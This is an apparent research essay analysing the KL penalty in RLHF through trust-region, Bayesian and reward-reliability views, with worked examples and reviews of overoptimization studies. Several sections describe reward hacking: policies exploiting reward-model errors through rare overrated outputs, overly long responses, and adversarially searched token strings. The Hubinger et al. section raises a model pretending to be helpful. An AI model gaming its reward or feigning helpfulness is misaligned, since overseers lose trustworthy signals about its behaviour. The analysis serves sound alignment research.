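π_{k+1} ∝ π_ref^(β/(β+η)) · π_k^(η/(β+η)) · exp(r/(β+η))

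where ∝ means "equal after renormalizing". The new policy is a weighted geometric average of the reference policy and the current one, tilted toward high reward.

If training settles down, π_{k+1} and π_k are the same policy π. Moving all the factors of π to one side leaves

π^(β/(β+η)) ∝ π_ref^(β/(β+η)) · exp(r/(β+η))

and raising both sides to the power (β+η)/β gives

π ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β)

This is the tilted reference, and it does not depend on η. For any positive β, the size of the step limit therefore affects how fast training converges but not where it ends up. Each update multiplies the difference in log probability between the policy and the tilted reference by η/(β+η), apart from normalization. With β = 1 and η = 9, each update removes a tenth of the remaining difference. Starting from the reference policy, training reaches the optimal policy for β = 1.92 after 7 updates and the one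 for β = 1.11 after 22.

With β = 0, there is no such destination. The update becomes π_{k+1} ∝ π_k · exp(r/η), so after k updates

π_k ∝ π_ref · exp(k·r/η)

For η = 10, the policy after 2 updates is the optimum for β = 5 in the earlier table. After 10 updates it is the optimum for β = 1, and after 100 it is the optimum for β = 0.1, a policy that produces almost only C. No single update has a KL above about 0.011 nats, which is roughly the limit TRPO used. Every update in a run can therefore stay within a tight limit while the policy still collapses onto the highest-reward response.

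Jaques and colleagues had noticed this too. They described the earlier method with a moving prior as solving the original RL problem, and grouped it with TRPO.

The calculation assumes exact updates. When updates are estimated from samples, the intermediate policies can affect the final one, as happened with the batch without C. This is the main reason to limit the size of each step.

### Hilton and Christiano on the pace of change

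If only the size of the change matters, a developer might be able to control it without a reference penalty. Jacob Hilton, who worked on the overoptimization curves mentioned earlier, suggested this in response to Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian argument. He thought that RLHF at the time optimized policies only a little, and that with so little optimization, any method that raises the reward while controlling how much the policy changes should work. In particular, a well-tuned PPO could do without the KL penalty in the reward, because its own implicit, local penalty would control the rate of change.

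The algebra supports him, within the limit he set. Ten exact updates with β = 0 and η = 10 produce the same policy as full optimization with β = 1. But the step limit doesn't end the run, so someone has to stop it after ten updates. A proponent of the Bayesian rationale can also use the equivalence, by describing the stopped run as a partial update of the same prior.

Paul Christiano, a co-author of Ziegler and colleagues' paper, was mostly interested in the KL penalty as a way to keep the policy exploring and to make it change slowly enough for the reward model to keep up. He regarded staying close to the original distribution for its own sake as something of a hack. He thought developers should often aim for a policy with no randomness, and should build variety into the reward if they want varied outputs.

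Christiano's worry about the reward model comes from the reliability rationale, but his remedy is to slow the policy's changes. This makes sense only if somebody keeps the reward model up to date, as Ziegler and colleagues did with online data collection. If the reward model is frozen, going slowly only postpones the errors. With β = 0, a tenfold increase in η makes the policy take ten times as many updates to reach the same overrated response.

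### Pairing the penalties

In standard RLHF with PPO, the reference penalty is part of the reward and the step limit is part of the loss. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) calls this treatment of the KL penalty ad hoc. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that it is also too restrictive. They say the updated policy has to stay near both the starting model and the current policy, and that the region near both shrinks as training moves the two apart.

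Their proposal is to use two KL penalties with a shared coefficient, which I will write as B in place of their β:

E[A] − B [α KL(π‖π_ref) + (1 − α) KL(π‖π_k)]

This is the two-penalty objective from above, with β = αB and η = (1 − α)B. Using the advantage A instead of the reward only subtracts a constant for each prompt. He et al. derive the same update and interpret it as a single penalty toward a moving reference, the geometric average of the starting model and the current policy. They argue that as training improves the current policy, this average moves closer to the optimum and lets the policy reach high-reward responses that the starting model rarely produced.

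They tested the idea by training Qwen2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to be helpful in dialogue. A larger model supplied the rewards and judged the results. Responses from standard PPO beat those from the starting model 80.9 percent of the time. PPO with paired penalties won 88.4 percent of the time, and adding clipping raised this to 90.4 percent.

Part of this gain may come from a weaker KL penalty. However much the average moves, exact training still ends at the fixed point, the tilted reference for β = αB. That product was 0.006 for the paired version without clipping and 0.009 for the version with it, compared with 0.03 for standard PPO. The paired runs therefore penalized distance from the starting model between a fifth and a third as much. They also used three times the learning rate and made one pass over each batch instead of four. He and colleagues tried coefficients as low as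 0.01 for standard PPO, so they didn't simply handicap it, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pairing.

Another of their experiments bears more directly on whether a step limit is enough. They turned the paired objective into a form of weighted supervised training and varied α with B fixed at 0.05. Lowering α improved performance and made responses longer. At α = 0, where only the penalty toward the current policy remained, the model wrote unnecessarily long responses, and 8 percent of them never reached an end marker. He and colleagues classify this as reward hacking. From the algebra, we would expect this result in a long run with a step limit, no reference penalty and an imperfect reward.

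### What the rationale predicts

If the reference penalty is there to control the size of changes, other settings that do the same should be able to substitute for it. A run with a lower learning rate, a tighter clipping range or fewer updates should need a smaller β, and a run with enough of these restraints should need no penalty. If adjusting these settings could not replace the penalty, that would be evidence against the trust-region rationale.

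If the penalty acts as a trust region, its strength should also depend on how noisy the gradient estimates are. Larger batches make an update less likely to miss a response like C, so they should permit larger steps and a smaller penalty, whereas batch size is irrelevant under the reliability rationale. Even with a perfect reward, a trust region would still guard against sampling noise.

On this account, the reference policy can be any recent policy that works well, including the model that training started from. A developer could therefore replace the reference with the current policy partway through training, which is called a reference reset. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mentions that the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model but can be an earlier RL checkpoint. Resets change the policy that training converges toward. If each round of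 training reaches its optimum before the reset, the policy after m rounds is π_ref · exp(m·r/β), renormalized, where π_ref is the original reference. Ten rounds at β = 1 therefore end at the optimum for β = 0.1. This is acceptable under the trust-region rationale, provided that each round is stable.

The trust-region view also gives no reason to expect a finished policy to match the tilted reference for its configured β. The final policy depends on the step sizes and on when training stops. RLHF Book shows a run with β = 0 in which the KL from the reference policy rises and then fluctuates, and describes this pattern as healthy.

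## The case that it is Bayesian inference

Korbak and colleagues treat the tilted reference as the goal of training, whereas under the trust-region rationale a run may stop before reaching it. In their account, the KL penalty needs no separate justification because it is how the prior enters the objective.

### Why maximizing reward is not enough

Without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward response, even if the reward is perfect. If several responses tie, any division of the probability among them is equally good. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. Better exploration wouldn't prevent it, because the optimum would be the same even if training sampled uniformly from all possible responses. They argue that a language model is a generative model, which should capture a varied distribution, and that it is a mistake to treat it as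 a policy for choosing the best action.

They cite losses of fluency and variety in seven kinds of task, from translation to video captioning, but this argument doesn't explain every collapse. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman tried a reward of 1 for any text containing "Paris" and 0 otherwise. Repeating the word earned nothing extra, yet the trained model's texts had little variety and mentioned Paris as often as possible. The idealized step-limited update, π_k ∝ π_ref · exp(k·r/η), would have kept all the texts that mention Paris in their original proportions. So this collapse came from how training approached the maximum, the kind of error a trust region addresses.

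### From a penalty to a posterior

The derivation of the tilted reference π* ended with KL(π‖π*) − log Z as the quantity to minimize. Multiplying by −β recovers the original objective:

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

In the three-response example at β = 1, log Z is 0.87 and the untrained policy's divergence from the tilted reference is 0.47 nats, so the policy's score is 0.87 − 0.47 = 0.40. During training, this divergence shrinks while the divergence in the penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), grows from zero.

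To read this as Bayesian inference, something has to count as evidence. Korbak and colleagues introduce a yes-or-no variable O, which equals 1 if a response is "optimal", and define

P(O = 1 | y) = exp(r(y))

This is the version for β = 1, and other values replace r with r/β. A probability can't exceed 1, so no reward may be above zero. Subtracting the highest reward from all of them ensures this and leaves the tilted reference unchanged. In the example, the rewards become −3, −2 and 0, and the probabilities of being optimal are 0.05, 0.14 and 1. Bayes' rule then gives

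P(y | O = 1) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)) / P(O = 1)

which is the tilted reference. For C, the prior is 0.05 and the likelihood is 1. The overall probability of an optimal response is 0.119, so C's posterior probability is 0.05/0.119, or 42 percent.

Exact posteriors are often too expensive to compute. Variational inference instead searches a manageable family of distributions for the member closest to the posterior. Here the family consists of every policy that the network can represent. The search starts from the log probability of the evidence, multiplied and divided by π inside the sum:

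log P(O = 1) = log Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)) = log E_π[exp(r) · π_ref/π]

The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

log P(O = 1) ≥ E_π[r] − KL(π‖π_ref)

The right-hand side is the RLHF objective at β = 1. Statisticians call it an evidence lower bound, and it falls below the left-hand side by exactly KL(π‖π*). Raising the bound therefore moves the policy toward the posterior. In the example, the left-hand side is −2.13 and the untrained policy's bound is −2.60, so the gap is the same 0.47 nats.

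### Control as inference

This way of turning decisions into inference is older than RLHF. *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?* credits early versions to Cooper and Shachter, who replaced the reward with a random variable so that maximizing reward meant maximizing a likelihood. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, studied a class of problems Todorov had introduced two years earlier. In these problems, a system's "free" dynamics describe how it behaves when nobody controls it. The controller minimizes the total cost of the states visited plus the KL divergence from the free dynamics. The best behavior is the free dynamics multiplied by exp(−cost) and renormalized.

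One of their tasks was to move a tower of four blocks to the opposite side of a ring with four positions. Left and right were equally good routes, and the solution moved the first block either way with equal probability. An ordinary optimal controller could always go left.

In these control problems, the KL term represents the effort of acting. Kappen and colleagues show that with Gaussian noise in continuous time, it is proportional to the square of the control signal. *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning* similarly models an animal's net reward as its reward minus the KL divergence from passive dynamics. Producing an unlikely sentence takes a language model no extra effort, so the penalty in RLHF needs a different interpretation. Korbak and colleagues interpret it as representing prior knowledge.

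The optimality variable comes from Levine (2018), *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. Levine admits that setting its probability to exp(r) may look like "a peculiar and arbitrary choice" but defends it because it produces a natural posterior. He also starts from a uniform prior over actions and observes that any other prior can be folded into the reward. In RLHF, adding β log π_ref to the reward and starting from a uniform prior gives the same posterior as using π_ref as the prior. The mathematics therefore doesn't determine which part is prior knowledge and which is evidence.

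Levine also describes a problem that matters for agents. Suppose one action has a 1 percent chance of a reward of 10 and otherwise earns nothing, while another always earns 1. The gamble is worth 0.1 on average. But the average of exp(r) is 221 for the gamble and 2.7 for the safe action, so conditioning on optimality favors the gamble by about 81 to 1 if the prior is even. The inference treats good luck as something the agent can choose. Variational inference avoids this if it holds the environment's probabilities fixed, and it then favors the safe action by about 2.5 to 1. The problem doesn't arise when a model writes a single response, because each chosen token is just added to the text, but it does arise when a model uses tools or talks to people.

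### Separating the target from the method

Korbak and colleagues think the main benefit of their view is that it separates two parts of fine-tuning, modelling, which defines the distribution the developer wants, and inference, which produces samples from it. If a trained model behaves badly, either the target distribution was wrong or the training didn't reach it, and these faults need different fixes.

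The target distribution does not have to use an exponentiated reward. A developer who wants a dialogue system never to swear can assign zero probability to every response containing a curse word and keep the others in their original proportions. If 10 percent of the reference policy's responses contain a curse word, the target's KL divergence from the reference policy is only 0.11 nats.

Rejection sampling can perform the inference without any training. It draws a response from the reference policy, keeps it with probability exp(r/β), and otherwise discards it and tries again. With the shifted rewards from the example, it keeps A 5 percent of the time, B 14 percent of the time and C always. Of the responses it keeps, 42 percent are C, as in the β = 1 posterior. The method samples that posterior exactly and takes about eight draws per kept response. RLHF and filtering at the time of use therefore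 aim for the same distribution, so a developer could in principle use slow sampling to check whether that distribution is any good before paying for a training run.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* applies this to models that developers can reach only through an API. It runs many copies of an agent in parallel and, at chosen steps, drops the copies that a separately trained network rates as unpromising and duplicates the promising ones. On SciWorld, a text simulator of elementary science tasks, a 3-billion-parameter model run with 25 copies outperformed the same model trained with GRPO. This result only loosely supports the equivalence, because the method's score comes from the best finished copy, which isn't a typical sample from the posterior.

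### The argument from distribution matching

Korbak and colleagues go further and question whether RL is an adequate framework for fine-tuning language models at all. They point to generative distributional control (GDC), which trains a model toward an explicit target distribution. GDC minimizes the "forward" divergence KL(π*‖π), whereas RLHF minimizes KL(π‖π*). The forward divergence averages over samples from the target instead of the policy, so minimizing it is no longer equivalent to RL. They say GDC gets results comparable to those of RLHF. This completes what they call a double dissociation, in which RL degenerates without divergence minimization, but divergence minimization still works without RL. They conclude that divergence minimization seems to account for RLHF's success.

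But neither half of the argument favors the Bayesian explanation over the reliability rationale, which predicts both results. The penalty also keeps the policy near text that the reward model can score reliably, and removing it removes that protection. GDC's target includes the reference model as a factor, so a successful GDC run also pulls the policy toward familiar text. In addition, the claim that RL degenerates without a penalty concerns training that runs to its optimum. A short run with step limits can stop at the same policy that a penalty would have produced.

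"Divergence minimization" is also not a single goal when the network can't match the target, because the best policy can depend on the direction of the divergence. A policy that always writes C has a reverse divergence of 0.87 nats from the β = 1 posterior, but its forward divergence is infinite because it never writes A or B. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, cites a comparison by Go and colleagues in which the two directions traded off alignment and diversity differently. The same thesis uses ideas from RL to make the gradient estimates in distribution matching less noisy. GDC shows that choosing a target first and then training toward it can work for fine-tuning, but that is far from showing that RLHF succeeds for the same reason.

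### RLHF as conditioning a predictor

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn et al., 2023) uses the Bayesian result in a safety argument. It treats a pretrained language model as a predictor of what text would appear in the world. A prompt conditions the predictor on particular words, and RLHF might condition it on a property, such as the text being helpful. The paper's "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is that a model trained with RLHF is still a predictor, with a condition built in, rather than an agent optimizing for reward. If so, developers can look for a safe condition. If the model is an agent, they have no reason to expect that changing the condition will stop it from pursuing its objective, perhaps deceptively.

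The coefficient β sets the strength of the condition. With no penalty the update is infinite, as if the observation were certain, and with a strong penalty it is modest. In one of Hubinger and colleagues' examples, the reward is 1 if a simulated camera image contains a cat and 0 if it doesn't. If 1 percent of the reference model's images contain a cat, the tilted reference raises this to 2.7 percent at β = 1 and to 99.6 percent at β = 0.1. As β approaches zero, the tilted reference approaches the reference model's own distribution over cat images, with all of its variety. A tiny β leads to collapse only when the reward ranks some acceptable responses above others.

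Hubinger and colleagues consider the hypothesis plausible but uncertain. If KL-penalized training converged to the posterior, that would make the hypothesis true. But RLHF models often show mode collapse, which departs from the posterior, and the researchers worry that it could be a sign of more troubling departures. Even exact convergence would leave an ambiguity, because a helpfulness reward fits both the condition "this is a very helpful AI" and the condition "this is an AI pretending to be helpful". If the two kinds of response earn the same reward, the tilted reference leaves their odds as they were in the prior, whatever the value of β.

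### Whether answers should be random at all

Christiano favors policies with no randomness because he thinks a model should usually give the answer that looks best given its beliefs. Randomness can help when a user draws several samples and the model can't see its earlier attempts. Even then, he would prefer to reward the model for solving the problem given that the previous attempts failed, because a repeated answer would then lose its value. Such a reward has to depend on the other responses. When each response is scored separately, some policy that gives only one response to each prompt always achieves the maximum reward.

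Korbak and colleagues concede that there is a case for caring only about the best output in translation or summarization. They reply that a full distribution lets developers measure the model's uncertainty, and that the single most probable output is often poor. Sampling many answers and combining them, for instance by taking the most common one, can work much better. These are good reasons to preserve a pretrained model's distribution, but weaker ones for wanting the tilted distribution. The 42 percent for C combines how often the reference policy writes C with how much people like it, so it isn't the probability that C is correct.

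The Bayesian side has a better answer, which is that feedback is imperfect. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a reward may make sense only up to a point, beyond which maximizing it becomes adversarial. Korbak argues in the thesis that developers will never be certain they have the right reward. Human text contains much information about human preferences that a reward can miss, and staying close to it could keep a model's behavior understandable to people. This is a serious reply to Christiano, but it restates the reliability rationale in Bayesian terms and would lose its force if the reward were perfect.

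### What β would have to mean

Bayes' rule has no adjustable coefficient. If exp(r/β) is the likelihood of some observation, then the observation determines β. Korbak and colleagues give an example in which the reward is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive. Then exp(r) is that probability, and the posterior at β = 1 is the reference policy's distribution over texts given that they are inoffensive. Using β = 0.5 would square the probability, as if two independent judges had each approved the text. Hubinger and colleagues suggest constructing rewards this way, from people's estimates of the probability that an output has some yes-or-no property.

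Bradley–Terry rewards are harder to interpret. A person comparing a sample from the reference policy with response A prefers the sample with probability 0.50 if it is another A, 0.73 if it is B and 0.95 if it is C. Given that the person preferred the sample, Bayes' rule puts the probability that it is C at 8 percent, not 42. The 42 percent figure comes from a different choice, in which a person picks one sample from a batch of 1,000, with about 700 A's, 250 B's and 50 C's, and each sample's chance of being picked is proportional to exp(r). So β = 1 matches one person's choice from a very large batch. A β of 0.1 matches ten people choosing independently and all picking the same sample, which is a lot of agreement to assume from a reward model trained on single comparisons.

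O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) object in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* that the "posterior" in control as inference generally has no close relation to the probability that an action is best. In their example, one unfamiliar action gives a reward of either +2 or −2 with equal probability, and many familiar actions give about 1. The unfamiliar action has an even chance of being the best, so a sensible agent in a long task tries it once to find out. With 100 actions, a uniform prior and β = 1, the inference method chooses the unfamiliar action only about 0.4 percent of the time, because the method uses only that action's average reward, which is 0.

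O'Donoghue and colleagues focused on exploration, and they grant that such methods do well where exploration isn't the bottleneck. But the gap in the likelihood also affects RLHF. A score of 3 has the same effect on the tilted reference whether the reward model learned from a thousand similar comparisons or from none. A full Bayesian treatment would distinguish the two cases, which a single β can't do.

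The generalized Bayesian updating of Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016) uses a loss in place of a true likelihood, making the posterior proportional to the prior times exp(−w · loss). The weight w sets how much the loss counts relative to the prior, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine it. RLHF has this form, with −r as the loss and 1/β as the weight. Someone who accepts the Bayesian rationale therefore still needs a separate argument for any particular β.

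Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their perspective offers "limited guidance" on choosing hyperparameters, the settings a developer fixes before training. *Agentic Monte Carlo*, which adopts the Bayesian view outright, sets β to 1. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, this gives a weak update. If the reference policy succeeds 10 percent of the time, the posterior succeeds only 23 percent of the time.

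### Predictions

Under the Bayesian rationale, the strength of the evidence should determine β. If the reward is a true log probability, β should be 1, and noisier judgments should produce smaller differences in reward. If a check proves that an answer is correct, β should be close to zero, but the model should still give the correct answers in the reference policy's proportions. Batch size, learning rate and the size of each update should affect only how well training approximates the posterior. The clearest difference from the reliability rationale is that an accurate reward is no reason to drop the prior.

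The finished model should also resemble the posterior in detail. For any two responses, training should change the log of their probability ratio by the difference in their rewards divided by the KL coefficient β, so doubling β should halve the change.

The Bayesian account also predicts how the KL changes during RLHF. Bai and colleagues found that reward rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL, a result Korbak and colleagues list as unexplained. The posterior implies this relationship if rewards under the reference policy follow a normal distribution, the case considered earlier with the error bounds. The KL is then s²/(2β²), where s is the standard deviation of those rewards, so halving β should quadruple the KL. In Stiennon and colleagues' runs, halving β from 0.10 to 0.05 raised the KL from 3.8 to 19.0 nats, a factor of five. This is roughly the predicted ratio, though the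 predicted KL itself depends on s.

On this view, resetting the reference policy is legitimate only when there is new evidence to learn from. Korbak's thesis describes alignment as a series of updates in which each posterior becomes the next prior and each stage adds evidence about human preferences. Resetting the reference and retraining on the same reward model, with no new judgments, would count the same evidence twice.

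## Does staying close keep the reward model accurate?

The reliability rationale assumes that a reward model's scores become less trustworthy as the policy moves away from the reference policy. Testing this requires gold rewards at many distances, and human labels are too expensive for that. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used a large reward model in place of the labelers.

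### A gold reward that is cheap to query

Their gold reward was the score from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, and set aside 10 percent for validation. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and recorded both rewards throughout.

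For the RL runs they used PPO, with no reference penalty except in one experiment on the penalty itself. They also tried best-of-n sampling, as Stiennon and colleagues had. Keeping the highest-scoring of n responses produces a new distribution over responses, whose KL divergence from the initial policy is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This comes to 1.4 nats for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000.

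One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", which had a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34.

Single prompts are noisy, and on this one the best of 30,000 had a higher gold reward than the sponge. Averaged over many prompts, though, the gold reward rose and fell smoothly. Writing d for the square root of the KL, and measuring gold reward from its starting level, Gao and colleagues fitted these two laws:

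best-of-n: gold reward = d(a − b·d)

RL: gold reward = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, a sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and b sets how soon it turns down. The gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for RL. On these curves, it falls back to its starting level at 4 times the peak's KL for best-of-n and at 7.4 times for RL. The RL formula can't be right very close to zero, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to 10 nats.

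Gold reward starts to decline later when the reward model is better. For RL, a was the same for proxies of every size and only b fell as they grew, which moves the peak to a higher KL. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than one, but a single pass over 8,000 helped noticeably. The size of the policy mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL. These results fit the rationale, under which the safe distance depends on the reward model and its data.

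Why does the gold reward fall at all? Plain noise can't explain it. If the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, then selecting for a high proxy reward raises the expected gold reward by

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

times the increase in the proxy. With equal variances, half of the apparent improvement is real, and that fraction never turns negative. Gao and colleagues think that the decline comes mainly from responses unlike the reward model's training data. In their example, longer answers are better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns to favor length, and the policy then pushes length past the point where it helps. That is the reliability rationale's own story, but it is their interpretation of the curves and the experiment doesn't isolate it.

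A gold reward model also only approximates human judgment. It may share errors with the proxies, which have the same GPT-3 architecture, and its labels may miss what people want. Earlier in 2022, Bai and colleagues had run a test using human comparisons. They split the comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, optimized policies against one model and scored the results with the other. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the held-out model's scores were lower, and this gap appeared sooner with smaller reward models. If anything, the test understates the problem, because both halves came from the same labelers judging the same kinds of text, and it can't detect errors present in both halves.

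### What the penalty added

Quality falls with distance from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues tested whether the penalty helps by varying β, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL, the penalized runs had a higher proxy reward than the unpenalized run, but no higher gold reward. All the runs followed the same curve of gold reward against KL, and the penalty only made them settle at an earlier point on it, an effect Gao and colleagues compare to early stopping. Because the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold reward, they left it out of their other experiments.

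The higher proxy reward is expected, because the penalty pushes training toward the tilted reference, which has the highest proxy reward of any policy with the same KL. In these runs, the extra proxy reward brought no gain in gold reward.

This result fits poorly with the view that the penalty finds better policies. It is compatible with the reliability rationale, under which stopping early protects a policy as well as a penalty that holds it at the same distance. With either method, the developer has to know where the peak is, which can't be determined from the KL alone.

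Gao and colleagues warn that the finding could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. They mostly kept PPO's default settings, and PPO's own step limit applied in every run.

### The same curve without a reward model

The tilted reference ties each reward to a ratio of probabilities:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Direct preference optimization (DPO) substitutes this expression into the Bradley–Terry model, where the Z terms cancel, and trains the policy itself to predict the labelers' choices. It needs no separate reward model, and the policy generates no text during training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for overoptimization in DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters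 to summarize Reddit posts, with seven values of β for each method. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones.

Win rates rose and then fell as the KL grew. With small values of β, models often did best after training on a quarter of the data, then got worse. The RL law fitted these win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic in the KL. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the results are stronger evidence for the rise and fall than for any particular formula. The 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

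This is a bit puzzling for the reliability rationale, because no reward model scores unfamiliar text during DPO. Rafailov and colleagues point to an under-constrained objective. The comparisons determine how the policy should rank the two responses in each pair, but they don't stop it from shifting probability to responses that nobody compared. The rationale can still apply if we treat the policy as its own reward model, which extrapolates badly beyond the labeled pairs. This would also explain why larger policies overoptimized less here but not in Gao and colleagues' experiments, since a larger policy in DPO is also a larger reward model.

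### A huge error for almost no KL

The experiments so far concern average behavior, but there is also a mathematical objection based on rare responses. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that for some kinds of reward error, no limit on KL is tight enough to keep the reward model accurate. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

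To see how this can happen, suppose that the reward model overrates one worthless response by 10⁶, and that the reference policy writes this response with probability 10⁻¹⁸. Nobody will ever see it in a sample. Now let the policy raise its probability to 10⁻³ and leave the proportions of everything else alone. The average proxy reward goes up by 10⁻³ × 10⁶ = 1,000. The KL is

10⁻³ · ln(10⁻³/10⁻¹⁸) + 0.999 · ln(0.999) ≈ 0.0345 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.034 nats

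For comparison, Ziegler and colleagues allowed their policies 6 to 10 nats of KL divergence. Of every 1,000 responses from this policy, 999 are as good as before and one is junk, yet the training run would look successful on a chart, with an enormous reward and almost no KL divergence.

Raising the KL coefficient β is a poor remedy. The tilted reference multiplies the response's probability by exp(10⁶/β), so β must exceed roughly 24,000 to stop this one response from outweighing all the others. With β that large, ordinary reward differences of 1 or 2 would have no visible effect on the policy.

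The general result concerns heavy-tailed rewards, where the probability of a reward above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. If we move a total probability of c/t onto the rewards above t and let t grow, the average reward rises by at least about c, since the moved probability now has a reward above t. The KL is about (c/t) · log(1/P), where P is the original probability of a reward above t. For a heavy tail, log(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the KL goes to zero while the gain in average reward does not. The σ√(2·KL) bound from earlier does not apply here because it assumes light tails.

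This shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. RL reinforces the responses that the policy samples, and the policy will not sample one with probability 10⁻¹⁸. Training would have to reach that response through a series of more likely responses with similar flaws. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on the training dynamics. They are more worried about runs that hold the KL to a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues' controller did. In such a run, once the reward is large, a policy can gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers.

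Kwa and colleagues also prove that overoptimization does not always occur. If the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, lowering β toward zero makes the tilted reference's true quality grow without bound.

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used both to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by a Llama chat model. The rewards looked approximately normal for Pythia on random tokens and for Starling on the Llama texts, which are much closer than random tokens to what a real policy writes. The distribution of Starling's scores on random tokens was ambiguous.

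Random sampling is unlikely to find one-in-10¹⁸ events, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling overrates, using a method designed for attacks on chatbots. The highest-scoring string they found scored 2.24, against an average of −0.33 for Llama's ordinary output, and had a log probability of about −1,340. A policy that wrote this string 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and gain only 0.026 in average reward. That is a small gain for a large divergence, the opposite of the catastrophic case. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so it can't rule out a string that Starling overrates more. Still, the evidence favors light tails for these two reward models.

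If the error is light-tailed, we still need to explain why the gold reward falls in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and quality are not independent. In one case they describe, the error averages zero at every level of quality but is large only for mediocre responses. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large positive errors, so selecting harder for score stops improving quality. If they are right, the damage in practice comes from errors of ordinary size that are correlated with bad responses, and a KL penalty is not especially effective against those.

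Other rewards may have heavier tails. A trading agent's profits, for example, are heavy-tailed. Clipping them to a fixed range would prevent the failure the theorem describes, but the agent would then treat a ruinous loss the same as a large one.

### Penalties that notice large ratios

KL misses the 10⁶ error because it averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities. The ratio for the bad response is 10¹⁵ and its logarithm is 34.5, so at a probability of 10⁻³ the response adds only about 0.03 to the KL. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1, so the same response contributes 10⁻³ × 10¹⁵ = 10¹². With a chi-squared penalty and a coefficient of 1, the best policy would give the response a probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹³ and gain almost nothing from it.

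Tang and colleagues' coverage bound is exact in this example. The reward model's root-mean-square error under the reference policy is √(10¹² × 10⁻¹⁸), or 0.001. The coverage coefficient is the square root of 10¹², or a million. Their product is 1,000, which is how much the average error rose. A reward model can therefore pass any test on the reference policy's samples and still be off by an average of 1,000 after a shift with very little KL divergence.

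Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) base a training method on this in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. They show that with rewards between 0 and R, the optimum under a KL penalty can multiply a response's probability by as much as exp(R/β). Adding a chi-squared term to the penalty lowers the limit to about 1 + R/β. For R = 10 and β = 1, the limits are about 22,000 and 11. Their algorithm changes one line of DPO, adding the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's probability to the log of that ratio. They prove that the amount of preference data it needs depends on how well the data cover the policy you want to match, whereas for ordinary DPO it can depend on the worst-covered policy the network could represent. The guarantee assumes that the network can represent the optimal policy, and the best coefficient depends on quantities a developer doesn't know.

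Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reach the chi-squared divergence from another direction. They call a reward a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the reference policy's behavior, and they say that reward hacking occurs when optimizing it leaves the true reward lower than it was at the start. (By this definition, a policy just past the peak of Gao and colleagues' curve is not yet hacking.) The argument for chi-squared is short. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and let ρ be their correlation. Then

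proxy = ρ · true + √(1 − ρ²) · noise

where the noise also has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the true reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to a new policy can't raise the average noise by more than √χ², the square root of the chi-squared divergence. So

ρ · (true gain) ≥ proxy gain − √(1 − ρ²) · √χ²

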